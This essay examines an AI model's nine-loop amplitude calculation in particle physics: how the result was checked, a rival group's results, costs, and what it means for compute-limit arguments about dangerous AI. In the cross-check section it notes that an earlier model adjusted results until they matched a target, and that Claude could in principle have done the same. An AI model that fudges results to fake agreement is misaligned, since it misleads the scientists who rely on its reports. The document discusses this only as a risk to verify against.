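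Nobody has calculated the nine-loop answer from Feynman diagrams, so physicists can only test whether a proposed answer has the properties the right one must have, and whether people who calculate it differently get the same result.

### Dixon's two weeks

新智元 reports that Dixon heard about the result on September 1, 2026, but doesn't list the tests he ran. His group had already challenged AI researchers to propose symbols for the group to check, and Claude's answer came in the group's format, so Dixon could probably run much of his existing checking code on it.

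Dixon and Liu's eight-loop paper shows what such a check can involve. They tested their answer in the collinear and multi-Regge limits and near the origin. They also tested it where the hexagon of momenta crosses itself, and where three of the particles could have come from a single real one. In each place, physicists know how the amplitude has to behave without knowing the rest of it.

A wrong answer rarely passes every check, as the one-loop form factor illustrates. Its symbol has six words, each with coefficient −1. If a coding error changes the coefficient of b ⊗ d to +1, the symbol is no longer integrable. Integrability requires b ⊗ d, c ⊗ e and a ⊗ f to have the same total as the other three words, but the totals are now −1 and −3, so no function has this symbol. If a second error changes c ⊗ d to +1 as well, both totals are −1 and the condition on branch cuts still holds, but relabeling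 the particles now changes the answer, which it should not. An error that doubles every coefficient satisfies all these rules and can be detected only in the collinear limit. At nine loops the rules connect far more coefficients, so a random error would almost certainly break at least one rule.

Dixon's group could also check the answer against its all-loop formulas for hundreds of individual coefficients. Finding the answer doesn't require these formulas, and a program with a wrong rule would be very unlikely to produce the predicted numbers by accident.

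Some errors are harder to catch because they satisfy all the general rules. For example, adding a multiple of the function Z to the six-loop answer contradicts nothing until the second layer of flux-tube data is checked. A coding error wouldn't normally produce an exact multiple of such a function. But a solver has to fix the last few coefficients from outside data, and a mistake in those data could leave an answer that looks correct almost everywhere. Dixon could have tested for this with the all-loop formula for the amplitude near the origin, as he and Liu had done at eight loops.

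### What the agreement between the two routes shows

Claude's direct route and its form-factor route gave the same value for all 107,053 nonzero coefficients in the comparison (张 says more than 100,000). This amounts to far fewer than 107,053 separate tests, because each route can only produce answers that obey the rules it started from. Once two such answers agree on enough coefficients, the rules force them to agree on the others. At eight loops, symmetry and the known endings left 191 unknowns in the form factor, so 191 well-chosen coefficients would have determined all the rest. The number at nine loops is probably larger, but still far below 107,053.

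Even a few hundred matches rule out coincidence and make it very unlikely that either program had a mistake of its own, such as a mistyped sign or a missing equation. They also support antipodal duality, which the form-factor route assumed and the direct route didn't use. If the duality had failed at nine loops, the form-factor route should have given a different answer or none at all. *Antipodal Self-Duality for Generalized Fishnets from Integrability* (Dixon, Duhr and colleagues, October 2026) described the duality as verified "very recently at nine loops with the aid of AI". The best available explanation for the duality is the self-duality of the four-particle form factor. Support for that explanation has also grown since 2023, and the self-duality is now known to hold to at least three loops for momenta confined to three dimensions.

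The two routes could still share some errors:

- **A misread paper.** Claude wrote both programs from the same group's publications. If it misunderstood a convention or a limit that both routes use, both answers would be wrong in the same way.
- **A wrong input.** The direct route builds on the published catalog of functions up to weight 11, and the form-factor route probably used part of it through the duality. A mistake in the catalog would affect both, though physicists have relied on it since 2019.
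- **A faulty comparison.** A program could compare a file with itself, or Claude could adjust one result until it matched the other, as an earlier model did with Matthew Schwartz's plots. Dixon's check is the main protection here, because it doesn't depend on Claude's own report of what agreed.
- **A wrong assumption.** Both routes assume that the alphabet and the rules about neighboring letters still hold at nine loops. If they didn't, the equations would probably have had no solution.

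The comparison also doesn't check the whole answer, because the form-factor route by itself covers only the parity-preserving surface. The coefficients of functions that vanish there can be wrong and the two results will still agree. Unless Claude also recovered the words with y letters from the form factor, as Dixon and Liu did, this part of the answer depends on the direct route and on Dixon's tests. The best check would be to compare it with a separate calculation of the whole symbol, which already exists.

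### Song He's nine loops, and ten

Song He, of the Institute of Theoretical Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is known in the field for the Cachazo–He–Yuan formula, another way of writing amplitudes. On September 17, eight days before Anthropic's announcement, he and two students, Jirong Jing and Xiang Li, posted data on Zenodo for the six-particle amplitude from two loops to nine, 新智元 reports. Claude had finished by the end of August, but its answer wasn't public yet, so neither side could have copied from the other's published files.

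韩 (2026) interviewed He for a Chinese science newspaper and gives the fullest account of this work in *我国科学家借助新方法与AI，突破最大超对称杨–米尔斯理论高圈计算难关*. The group found the nine-loop symbols of both the MHV and NMHV amplitudes, and by October 1 it had both at ten loops as well. The NMHV results are a particularly big step, four loops beyond the public data of Dixon's group. The group then used antipodal duality in the opposite direction from Claude, turning its ten-loop MHV symbol into the three-particle form factor's symbol, which has 538,819,472,142 terms.

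Li and Jing's main idea was to use symmetry at every step of the calculation, not just to discard candidates at the end. From the start, they split the problem into smaller parts according to how the mathematical objects behave under the symmetry. Han doesn't give the algorithm, but a simple case shows why splitting helps. From any function f(u, v) you can make f(u, v) + f(v, u), which stays the same when u and v trade places, and f(u, v) − f(v, u), which changes sign. Equations that respect the symmetry never mix the two kinds, so a computer can solve for each kind separately, which takes less memory and less work. If the work grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, two systems of 500 unknowns take a quarter as much work as one system of 1,000.

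This built on several years of preparation. Zhenjie Li, a former PhD student in the group, had developed more efficient algorithms for bootstrap calculations. Xiang Li and Xuhang Jiang, a former postdoc, had then turned the steps into reusable programs, and the group plans to add the new method to its software package, AsymBoot. The group had also worked on a harder, related problem. *Heptagon Symbols at Five Loops and All-Loop Sequences* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the bootstrap to the seven-particle MHV and NMHV amplitudes, using the same kinds of rules about first letters, last letters and neighbors. The nine-loop run for both six-particle amplitudes took no more than half a day, and the ten-loop run took less than a day. He points out that these times exclude the years of work on theory, algorithms and programs, and the preparation of the input data.

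AI had a smaller part in this project than in Anthropic's. He told 韩 that it helped with the tedious calculations for imposing the physical conditions and with automating some of the steps. The researchers came up with the algorithms. 新智元 reports that the model was OpenAI's GPT-6 and cites Dixon as saying that it worked out some of the constraints within a framework that humans had built. Von Hippel writes on 4gravitons that the other group had "a much smaller amount of AI assistance". Dixon and von Hippel presumably learned this from He's group, so the three accounts aren't independent. He also had a reason to emphasize the human part, because he used the interview to argue that training students matters more than showing how hard a calculation AI can do. Jing had just finished an undergraduate degree at Ningbo University when he joined the project. None of these accounts says how much of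 the code GPT-6 wrote.

| | Claude | Song He's group |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitudes | MHV | MHV and NMHV |
| Highest loop order | nine | nine on September 17, ten by October 1 |
| Form of the answer | probably the full function | symbol |
| Who devised the method | mostly Dixon's group, in published papers | the group itself, building on the published bootstrap |
| What the AI did | planned the calculation and wrote the programs | helped to impose constraints and automate steps |
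| When it became public | September 25 | September 17 |

The table has "probably" because the accounts of Claude's run describe only a symbol. But 韩 writes that Claude obtained the MHV amplitude as a function, and that He's group would need further information to turn its symbols into functions. 韩's article is based on an interview with He, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate a competitor's result. 韩's account also fits von Hippel's statement on 4gravitons that the other group got "most of the result". So Claude probably found the constants that the symbol leaves out, but they have the least outside support of any part of its answer, because He's symbols can't test them.

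### Has anyone compared the two answers?

Dixon and colleagues come closest to reporting a comparison between the groups. They cite both Claude's data and He's when they call the duality verified at nine loops. If they matched He's amplitude with Claude's form factor, that would be such a comparison, at least on the parity-preserving surface. But their sentence doesn't make clear which results they matched, and they may only mean that Claude's two routes agree.

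According to the published sizes, He's ten-loop form factor has about 322 times as many terms as the eight-loop one. If each additional loop multiplies the number of terms by the same factor, that factor is just under 18, and the nine-loop symbol should have about 30 billion terms, as Claude's does. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since an answer with wrong coefficients could easily have the same number of terms.

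A proper comparison shouldn't be difficult, since both sets of files are on Zenodo. The two groups may divide out different standard factors or name the letters differently, but someone could work out the translation at low loop orders, because He's files start at two loops and SLAC hosts the MHV answers of Dixon's group through seven loops. They could then apply the translation at nine loops and subtract one symbol from the other. A nonzero difference would mean that at least one group had made a mistake. Since He's symbol isn't limited to the parity-preserving surface, the comparison would also test the words with y letters, which Claude's own cross-check probably missed.

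The He group used the same kind of bootstrap as Dixon and Claude, so agreement between their results wouldn't prove the assumptions they share. The flux-tube and multi-Regge predictions are better tests of those assumptions, because physicists derive them without assuming an alphabet.

Both results seem to be public mainly as data so far, without a full paper on either nine-loop calculation. 张 wrote in late September that physicists still had to examine the details of Claude's method.

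### Can readers trust the account of how Claude did it?

Anyone with the right expertise can check the answer from the files without having to trust Anthropic, Dixon or von Hippel. The files can't show how many prompts Claude received, whether a physicist gave it a hint, or whether earlier runs failed. Readers depend for that information mostly on Anthropic's employees and on what they told von Hippel, whom the company paid for his guest post.

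Von Hippel says on 4gravitons that he asked for payment because he is a freelancer with no salary, and writing the post for free would have used up what is effectively his vacation time. Anthropic asked him to clarify a few things and add more scientific detail, but he says he didn't change the message. He had avoided signing anything so that he could tell readers if the company pushed him too far, and he says it didn't. He doesn't expect the job to lead to a longer business relationship, so he sees no incentive to lie for Anthropic.

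This is a good answer to the worry that Anthropic bought his opinion, but it doesn't address selection. Anthropic contacted him after the run had succeeded, and he would know about earlier failures only if the company had told him. Neither 张 nor 新智元 says whether there were any.

The logs would settle most of this, but von Hippel hasn't seen them and isn't suspicious enough to ask for them. He was somewhat more demanding about OpenAI's gluon paper, when he wanted to know about steering, failed attempts and cost. This time he knows the cost and what the physicists say they typed, but has to take their word for the rest.

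His best argument is that other scientists can try the same public model. 新智元 gives the release date of Claude Fable 5.1 as September 1, the same day Dixon heard about the result. The run was finished by then, so Anthropic's physicists apparently used the model shortly before outsiders could. That doesn't weaken the argument much, because what matters is whether outsiders can try it now. A bigger problem is that repeating the nine-loop problem would no longer be a clean test, because two groups have put the answer online and a model with internet access could find it. Researchers would learn more by giving Claude a comparable problem with no published answer.

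Dixon's independence matters more for judging the answer than for judging the account. He reportedly received usage credits from Anthropic, and he benefits if the answer is right because Claude used his methods. He describes the checking as mutual, since Claude's result also confirmed his group's earlier work. But if the answer had been wrong, his own record would have stood, so he had at least as much reason to look for an error. The data are public, so a careless verdict would also embarrass him, and I expect other physicists in such a small field would find the mistake fairly quickly.

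### Should Anthropic have asked first?

Von Hippel writes on 4gravitons that he was "more than a little blindsided" by Anthropic's decision to contact Dixon only after it had the answer. He feels lucky that Dixon doesn't seem angry with him, and says anger would have been understandable.

He has since told Anthropic to contact one of the scientists involved before it attempts any of the other problems in his post. This is partly a matter of politeness, but he also thinks it would help the company understand the problem correctly and plan how to verify the result. The nine-loop amplitude was particularly easy to verify because there were known limits to test it against and an expert had the tools ready. Without such checks, a company might end up with an answer that nobody could confirm.

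Anthropic's approach also had an advantage. If Dixon had advised the company beforehand, it would have been harder to tell how much of the work was Claude's. Physicists don't normally warn their competitors either. Dixon seems to have learned of He's result only once it was finished, and he joked that people apparently like to come and tell him they have done nine loops. He said he had been scooped first by a machine, and then by humans and a machine together. A company could avoid most of the conflict by asking an expert how to check an answer, but not how to find it.

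But early notice would also have told Dixon's group that someone else was about to try the problem. 新智元 writes that the group had been stuck on nine loops since 2023. That is a stronger claim than any in the group's papers, but the group was certainly training transformers with higher loops in mind. Dixon says he isn't heartbroken. Kyle Cranmer, who works with him on the transformers, wrote on X that he had just found out that Anthropic had scooped his group and that he was still taking it in. He wasn't very surprised, but he wished the group had had the time and resources to put into the problem.

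## Did the calculation stay within an academic's computing resources?

Yes, if training the model doesn't count. Claude's code for the direct route needed about $100 of rented processors. Claude's own usage brought the total to one or two thousand dollars per route, which an academic could pay from an ordinary research grant. Training Claude, however, took far more computing than any university has. The dates are also a problem, because Anthropic seems to have released the model only after the run had finished.

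### The bill

The only detailed hardware figure is for the direct route. According to 新智元, running its Python code cost $100, the price of renting 96 CPUs for a week. Antipov (2026) gives the same price and duration but specifies 96 processor cores in *Claude самостоятельно решил задачу квантовой физики за прежним пределом человеческих расчётов*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab. They probably mean the same thing, since cloud companies often call each core or half-core they rent out a CPU. A single large server can have 96 cores.

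A week on this hardware comes to

96 × 24 × 7 = 16,128 CPU-hours

so $100 works out at about 0.6 cents per hour. That is cheap. Large cloud companies usually charge several cents at list price, and less for spare capacity that they can take back at short notice. At five cents an hour, the same week would cost about $800. The reported price may therefore depend on a good deal, but even without one the code would have cost less than $1,000 to run.

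Both outlets say each route would cost an ordinary user $1,000 to $2,000, and 张 gives the same range. All three articles report on Anthropic's announcement, so they don't independently confirm the cost.

| | Direct route | Form-factor route |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | about $100 | no separate figure |
| Claude's usage | about $900 to $1,900 | no separate figure |
| Total | $1,000 to $2,000 | $1,000 to $2,000 |

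Von Hippel put the cost at "$1,000 or so" on 4gravitons, which matches the low end for one route. Running both routes as a cross-check would cost $2,000 to $4,000.

He also writes that the language model accounted for 90% or more of the computing power used. This agrees with the table, where the code makes up 5% to 10% of the direct route's total. He says it feels "crazy" to use roughly ten times the computing power the job would have needed if a human had written the code.

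The factor of ten is a ratio of prices, though. Claude runs on different chips from the bootstrap code, and a user may pay much more or less than the computing costs Anthropic. A better measure would start from the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Schwartz used 36 million tokens for his paper on the C-parameter, but there is no published count for the nine-loop run.

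The ratio also doesn't include wages. A postdoc on $65,000 a year costs more than $5,000 a month, and a human could easily take more than a month to write this code from scratch. Claude's usage was therefore cheap compared with paying a programmer, even though it was expensive compared with the processors.

### What academics have

The direct route is well within the range of calculations that academics already do. It needed about a sixth of the 100,000 processor hours in von Hippel's supercomputer example. If the form-factor route needed the same amount, the two together would take about a third of those hours.

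University clusters often have thousands of cores, and a week on 96 of them is a routine request. In the US, academics can also apply to the ACCESS program for free time on large shared computers. Its entry-level awards have been as large as 400,000 credits, and on many machines one credit equals roughly one processor hour. The direct route would use about 4% of an award that size.

Even the cluster von Hippel remembers from his research days might have been enough, since its twenty machines would need about five cores each to make 96. A desktop computer with 16 cores would take about six weeks, if the program ran equally well on it.

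Memory could be a tighter limit than processor time. A cluster gives a job a fixed amount of memory, and a program that needs more will usually crash. Claude had to shrink the form-factor system to fit it in memory. None of the articles reports how much memory either route used. Rented machines with 96 cores typically have a few hundred gigabytes, which many university clusters can match, so memory probably wouldn't have stopped an academic either.

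Song He's group provides more direct evidence, because its members are academics and their nine-loop run took no more than half a day, although Song He has not said what hardware they used. Claude used SymPy for the direct route, and SymPy is slow for very large calculations, so the problem probably requires fewer than 16,128 hours.

The nine-loop calculation was still large compared with earlier AI projects in physics. It used about 400 times as many processor hours as Schwartz's.

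The cost is just as ordinary for an academic. Von Hippel has applied for grants that budgeted more than $1,000 a year for travel, and he thinks spending that money on a result is much more useful than spending it on airfare. He contrasts this with the $15 million he says OpenAI paid to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Very few academics could spend that much on one calculation. He thinks the nine-loop result shows a lot about what a theorist can do with a spare $1,000, but little about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs.

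### Failed runs, people's time and discounts

The reported prices are for successful runs, and nobody has said publicly whether others failed. If Anthropic's physicists needed several attempts, an academic should expect to pay for several too. If one attempt in five succeeded, for example, a route would cost $5,000 to $10,000 on average. Many grants could still cover that, but it would no longer be a casual experiment. If one in 50 succeeded, the average would be $50,000 to $100,000, and most theorists would hire a postdoc instead.

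Antipov says Claude's programs also reproduced the known eight-loop answer, and that 1,000 randomly chosen coefficients matched the published ones. He doesn't say whether the price includes this test, but an eight-loop run should be much cheaper than a nine-loop one, so it wouldn't change the total much.

People's time probably cost more than the computing. Claude needed little supervision during the run, but Dixon took about two weeks to check the answer. At a salary of $150,000 a year, two weeks of full-time work would come to almost $6,000, more than both routes cost together. An academic who repeated this kind of project would need the same expertise or have to ask a busy colleague for help. However, von Hippel's condition concerns computers, and physicists have to check each other's calculations anyway.

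Discounts could distort the price in either direction. In *'The math doesn't work'*, Caswell (2026) describes an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that heavy users of Claude and ChatGPT subscriptions get far more computing than they pay for; a $200 monthly plan can provide thousands of dollars' worth. If the nine-loop price assumed such a plan, the computing could actually cost several times more, and academics might lose access to it once the company raised its prices.

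The estimate of $1,000 to $2,000 probably uses pay-as-you-go rates, since a few days of work on a $200 plan wouldn't cost that much. If so, the subscription discount didn't make the calculation look cheaper than it was. An academic with a subscription might even pay less than the reported price, if the plan's usage limits allowed such a long run.

### Should training count?

Anthropic had to train Claude before anyone could ask it about amplitudes, and none of the reported figures separates out the cost of training.

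Scientists usually don't count the cost of developing their tools. A physicist who uses Mathematica counts the license fee and the processor hours, but not what Wolfram Research spent on developing the program or what Intel spent on designing the chip. Similarly, a university doesn't add the cost of Dixon's education to the cost of his calculations. Von Hippel's wording on 4gravitons also suggests leaving out the cost of training the model, since he asks for resources that an academic "has access to", and an academic can have access to a trained model without being able to train one.

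Customers may already be paying for some of the training through the price of usage. Suppose, for illustration, that a company spent $1 billion training a model and its customers spent $10 billion using it. A fair share of the training would be ten cents per dollar of usage, or at most $200 for each route. The share would be larger if fewer people used the model, and the company might not recover it at all if it sold usage at a loss.

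The case for counting Claude's training is stronger than the comparison with ordinary software suggests. People write most software by hand, but training is an enormous computation, and von Hippel wanted to limit computing power. A skeptic could say that Anthropic had only done the big computation earlier, in a data center no academic could afford. An academic who relies on Claude also depends on a company that can raise its prices or withdraw the model.

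As far as anyone has reported, Claude's training did not do any part of this particular calculation. The skeptic's argument would be stronger if it had. Anthropic's physicists used a general model, and the few weeks between the challenge and the answer left little time to train one for the purpose. The nine-loop coefficients also weren't available to learn from. Training gave Claude whatever it knew about the bootstrap and the skill to write the programs, much as a PhD does for a human. A computer still had to solve the equations, which took 96 cores a week by the direct route.

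I would therefore leave training out of this condition. It matters more for von Hippel's wider argument, which is about how much computing power anyone can build rather than what a university can afford.

### When did the run take place?

Claude must have done the work between August 7, when von Hippel issued the challenge, and the end of the month, when von Hippel heard about the answer. If the direct route, which took a week of computing, was complete by then, it must have started by about August 24.

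That is before September 1, the release date 新智元 gives for Fable 5.1. But von Hippel writes that Anthropic "didn't use an internal model for this", and 张 calls Fable 5.1 a public model.

These statements are compatible if he meant that the model was public by the time he wrote. His post appeared on September 25, more than three weeks after the reported release. "Internal" would then mean a model that Anthropic keeps for itself. Anthropic had used such a model earlier in the summer; its *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published on August 10, credits a result related to the Riemann hypothesis to "an unreleased research version of Claude".

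The simplest explanation is that the physicists worked at Anthropic and could use Fable 5.1 a little before everyone else. It's also possible that the reported release date is wrong, or that they started with an older public model and switched to Fable 5.1 later.

So an academic probably couldn't have made the same run in August, even with enough money and processors. Anthropic had already launched Claude Science on June 30 as a beta for Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise subscribers, according to *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* (Buntz, 2026). But subscribers would have had to use it with an older model, and nobody has published a test of whether an older model could finish the nine-loop problem.

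This head start does little to weaken the result. Von Hippel's condition limits computing resources, and Anthropic's physicists needed no more than an academic has. The run also took place at most a few weeks before the model's release. An academic with a subscription could have tried the problem with the same model from September 1, more than three weeks before Anthropic announced its answer and about two weeks before Song He's group posted its data.

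An academic could run the calculation now, and might not have to rent processors. Buntz writes that Claude Science can work on a laptop, a Linux machine or the login node of a computing cluster, where researchers submit their jobs. Large files stay on the lab's own computers, and Claude receives only the context it needs for each step. A physicist could therefore use a university cluster at no extra charge and pay only for Claude.

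Antipov reports that Anthropic's physicists published the complete data, reference values and a description of the checks, but not the code that Claude wrote for the calculation. An academic who wants to repeat the direct route therefore has to write their own code or pay Claude to do it again. Rerunning the original code would cost even less, about $100.

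## Did AI get past a limit on computing power?

There was probably no big limit on computing power for Claude to get past, because the nine-loop calculation needed far less computing than von Hippel had expected. Physicists had mainly lacked the time to write and organize the programs.

Taken literally, von Hippel's third condition is met if an expected limit turns out not to matter, and this limit didn't matter. But his wider argument depends on why. Claude may have found a shortcut through a calculation that would otherwise have required too much computing power, or the calculation may have been feasible all along and nobody had written the code.

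### Evidence for a shortcut

Von Hippel thought that an AI would need a novel technique to avoid the heavy computing. In April 2026 Dixon said there were too many equations to solve. In June he and Li wrote that they expected antipodal duality to be essential beyond eight loops, which suggests that they thought the direct calculation was too hard. Less than three months later, Claude reached nine loops by direct calculation, without using the duality, on hardware that many universities would lend a physicist for free.

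The form-factor route also ran into an obstacle, because the equations didn't fit in memory until Claude reduced the number of unknowns. Having fewer unknowns could have saved time too, since solving n equations for n unknowns takes about n³/3 steps if none of the coefficients are zero. One processor core can do roughly a billion such steps per second.

| | Unknowns | Memory, at worst | Processor time, at worst |
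|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reduction | about 1.85 million | 27 terabytes | 600,000 hours |
| After the reduction | about 76,000 | 46 gigabytes | 40 hours |

Most of the coefficients start as zero, so the true figures are probably lower, especially in the first row. In the worst case, though, Claude reduced the job from about a hundred large servers to one.

This is the best evidence for a shortcut, but Claude didn't strictly need the reduction, since the direct route also gave the answer. Even the full system was within reach of academic supercomputers. At worst it needed about 600,000 processor hours, six times the figure in von Hippel's supercomputer example, which would cost some $30,000 to rent at five cents an hour. The reduction saved a lot of computing time, but the calculation was feasible without it.

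### Evidence that the code was missing

Computing power can't explain the three-year wait for the nine-loop answer. The direct route used 96 processor cores for a week, and physicists could have rented those just as easily in 2023. If Dixon's group had had the finished program then, it could have had the nine-loop answer within weeks of the eight-loop one.

The program might contain a new idea that reduces the computing needed. The published catalog of functions stopped seven letters short of what Claude needed, and Anthropic hasn't released the code that covered the rest. But neither Dixon nor von Hippel, in his follow-up on 4gravitons, credits Claude with such an idea.

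Song He's group reached nine loops at about the same time with much less help from AI. The group reports that its method can build the huge list of candidate functions on a single workstation. If the whole nine-loop calculation also ran on such a machine, it took no more than half a day for two amplitudes, while Claude's direct route took a week for one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because He's group stopped at the symbol and Claude probably found the constants as well. Still, the clearest reduction in computing came from two students, who found a way to use symmetry at every step.

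Their success suggests that physicists had to do more than run the old method. 韩 writes that beyond eight loops, knowing the rules was no longer enough, because organizing them efficiently was a hard problem in itself. But that is a problem of algorithms and programming, which people can solve by thinking and testing, without waiting for bigger computers.

The people involved also describe a shortage of time. Kyle Cranmer wished that Dixon's group had had more time for nine loops, and Song He told 韩 that the scarce things now are attention, scientific taste and judgment. AI is good at the painstaking work that a busy group postpones. Schwartz listed code generation and tireless iteration among Claude's strengths, and his own project went through 110 versions of a paper. Von Hippel may have seen a wider effect of this at the field's main conference in summer 2026, where he was struck by how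 many software packages the QCD talks mentioned. He wondered on 4gravitons whether tools like Claude Code were making such packages easier to write.

### Claude used more computing, not less

Von Hippel estimates that running the language model took at least 90% of the computing, so using Claude saved people's time but meant spending more on computing. At the reported prices this was a very good trade, but the third condition was meant to test for the opposite.

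A better test would compare the computing that a task needs before and after an AI improves the method. Researchers have tried this on the equations that theorists use to reduce loop integrals. There are infinitely many of these equations, and more than enough to fix the answer, so the question is which finite set is cheapest to solve. On a slide headed "Can AI optimize computation time?", Dixon listed three approaches:

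- **Genetic algorithms**, which von Hippel and Wilhelm used. They vary the best rules found so far and keep the improvements.
- **FunSearch**, in which a language model writes many small programs and builds on the ones that score best.
- **Reinforcement learning or simulated annealing**. The first learns from rewards. The second searches at random and gradually becomes choosier.

Dixon's verdict in April was "Still early days". Von Hippel and Wilhelm had mostly rediscovered the best rules already in use. If an AI cut the computing power needed for these reductions by a factor of a thousand, anyone could measure the improvement, and it would be much stronger evidence that AI can get around a shortage of computing power than the nine-loop result is.

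### The problem and the method

Von Hippel had said that the work in these calculations typically grows exponentially or even factorially with each loop, but the rate depends on the method. The number of Feynman diagrams grows very rapidly. The bootstrap avoids the diagrams, and its list of candidates for the six-particle amplitude only about triples with each loop. Physicists achieved that reduction in work over the past 15 years, and it is far larger than any Claude added.

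Other parts of the field have similar examples. At the same summer conference, Michael Borinsky presented a theorem that certain classes of amplitudes can be computed in a time that grows only as a power of the number of loops, even when the number of diagrams grows factorially. Von Hippel found the examples impressive but doubted that the method would work for the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles. He also couldn't tell whether Bo Feng's new algorithm for reducing loop integrals avoided the heavy computing or only moved it somewhere else.

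A clever method can make an otherwise hopeless calculation possible with little computing power, as von Hippel's argument about AI supposes. But the problem has to contain a pattern that the method can use. Planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills, which physicists picked for its symmetry, has many such patterns. Most problems outside the field have much less symmetry.

### What this means for the argument about dangerous AI

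Von Hippel wanted to test critics' claim that the scariest AI scenarios would take too much computing power. He assumed that the big problems in amplitudes were also limited by computing power, and the nine-loop result bears mainly on that assumption. The assumption was wrong for this problem, because researchers already had access to enough computing power. The result therefore doesn't show whether AI can get past such limits, or how much computing power self-replicating nanobots or a simulated mind would need.

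This case does give critics a reason to be more careful. Von Hippel had worked on the amplitude for years and still misjudged what the next loop would take. If specialists can be wrong about a well-studied calculation, rough estimates for technology that doesn't exist yet could be wrong too. A critic who says something would take too much computing power should explain whether this is true of every possible method or only of known ones.

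How much such a mistake matters depends on how fast the required computation grows with the size of the problem. The computation needed for a brute-force simulation of a molecule, for example, can double with each extra electron orbital. A 14,000-fold saving, roughly what the table shows, would then allow only about 14 more orbitals. Chemists use approximations that need much less computation than brute force, and an AI might find better ones. But the nine-loop amplitude doesn't show how good those could be.

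People who dismiss the scenarios can fairly say that nobody has yet seen AI break a computing limit in this field. But the result also gives people who worry about them fair grounds to argue that experts' sense of which calculations are practical has proved unreliable, and that AI can now do skilled work that used to delay projects.

The second point may matter more for less exotic dangers. In his Halloween post, *An AI Apocalypse, but Just for You*, von Hippel lists scenarios from attacks on key infrastructure and engineered viruses to nanotech that devours the world. Hackers need skill and patience much more than they need supercomputers, so a system that can follow a complicated published recipe for days is more relevant to hacking than to nanotech, though von Hippel doesn't draw this conclusion himself.

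The Halloween post is mostly about a more personal loss. Von Hippel describes mathematicians who fear that someone will hear about their problem, try it on a whim with AI, and get too far ahead to catch. Something close to that happened to Dixon's group. If skilled work was the scarce resource, the people who had the skill are the first to feel the change.

### Von Hippel's verdict

Von Hippel gave his verdict in two posts on September 25, the guest post for Anthropic and the follow-up on his own blog. In the follow-up, he accepts that the problem needed less computing than he had expected. He compares it with the Millennium problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, and calls it a lot easier but also a lot cheaper.

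He also writes that he "didn't learn that much about the bigger questions" and is still not an expert on AI. This is a modest conclusion, given that he had said in August that he would really start to worry when AI did something meaningful in his field. It also fits his argument, which depended on a shortage of computing power.

In a later post on 4gravitons, von Hippel says part of the guest post's point was that he now has no clear idea of what is possible in the field. He had thought of nine loops as a major computation, but it turned out to be fairly easy for anyone with the time to program it. There could well be more problems like that. 新智元 draws the same lesson in its report on the guest post, and suggests that science has many more easy problems left to solve than people had imagined.

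### Recipes and principles

Dixon took the result more personally. In the text that 新智元 translates, he writes that most of the theorists around him had accepted that language models would change physics sooner or later but didn't know when it would happen to them, and that for him it happened on September 1.

He still considers carrying out a complicated recipe a huge win, but distinguishes it from proposing new physical principles before humans do, which Claude hasn't done. The Chinese newspaper's editors make a similar point in a comment on 张's article, calling AI a powerful partner that doesn't yet pose new problems or create new models.

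Dixon's distinction also applies to computing power. How much a calculation needs depends largely on the recipe, and anyone who follows the same recipe faithfully will need roughly the same amount. In the history of this amplitude, the big reductions came when physicists discovered something new, such as antipodal duality or the rules about neighboring letters. An AI that could make discoveries like these would have a much better chance of getting past a real limit. But some reductions don't need new physics. He's students achieved theirs by using a known symmetry and finding a better way to organize the equations.

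### Which problems can AI solve?

Von Hippel offers a rule of thumb in the follow-up. If you can't solve a problem but think someone with expertise in another field or better programming skills could, AI probably can too.

The earlier results in this field fit the rule fairly well. The proof in OpenAI's gluon paper is a good example of expertise from elsewhere, because it used an old technique that none of the paper's human authors regularly work with. Schwartz's C-parameter project mostly needed patient calculation. But an expert had to supervise it and spent hours finding one wrong formula, so a problem that is "solvable with AI" may still take a lot of human work.

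The nine-loop result also fits von Hippel's rule, but only in hindsight. Someone with better programming skills and enough time could have done it. In early August, though, von Hippel thought the problem needed a new technique, so his rule wouldn't have led him to expect success. Using the rule requires knowing why a problem is still unsolved, and he had been wrong about the reason.

An anonymous commentator on X had a better guess. Shortly before the challenge, von Hippel wrote that this commentator thinks AI is great at physics calculations where people mostly know the methods and goals and only have to work out the math. The commentator doesn't expect real creativity or judgment from it. The nine-loop problem is a nearly ideal case for this view because it had a known method and a precise goal.

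Von Hippel's rule also leaves out a lot of science. He gives the example of quantum gravity, where he thinks the difficulty is deciding "which bullets you're willing to bite", meaning which unwelcome consequences of a theory you will accept, rather than technical skill. He thinks that if AI ever settled the question, it would do so by being extraordinarily persuasive. Some fields also need experiments. People are building laboratories that AI can run, and he leaves it to experimentalists to judge how far those will get.

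### Problems that suit Claude

Schwartz has tested the part of the rule about other fields. In his earlier project, he struggled to make Claude behave like a graduate student. His next guest post for Anthropic, *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026), describes what happened when he stopped trying to do that and let Claude look for "Claude-shaped" problems, the ones that best suit current language models.

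This led him to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations in quantitative science. Sciences with little else in common use similar calculations, and Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. DeepTech深科技's *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026) reports a total of 36 problems in 18 fields over three months. Schwartz released version 1.0 of BootLoops on October 1 under a license that lets anyone use and change the code.

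This is good evidence that AI can bring in expertise from other fields. Few physicists know population genetics well enough to notice that a familiar calculation would be useful there. But many of the connections were correct but not very interesting at first, so Schwartz had to work with experts in each field, who steered the toolkit toward questions that people there care about.

Anthropic didn't have this difficulty with nine loops, because von Hippel had already named the problem and researchers in the field already wanted the answer. The problem also suited Claude very well, because it had a published method, known answers at lower loops to test the code on, and many ways to check the final result. Anthropic chose it from several problems that von Hippel had listed.

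That kind of selection matters when you judge AI by its successes. If a scientist looks for problems that suit the tool, a long list of solved problems shows that many such problems exist, but not how likely the tool is to solve a problem that someone else needs solved. Schwartz himself notes that academics who try the models on their own work often feel that their experience doesn't match the confident talk about AI revolutionizing science.

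### Von Hippel's warning

Von Hippel doesn't want readers to treat the nine-loop result as the limit of what AI can do. He writes that the technology is clearly improving and that Anthropic probably couldn't have done this six months earlier. He says that "if you think there's a limit, you need to argue for it," and that nobody should assume AI will never be more powerful or cheaper than it is now.

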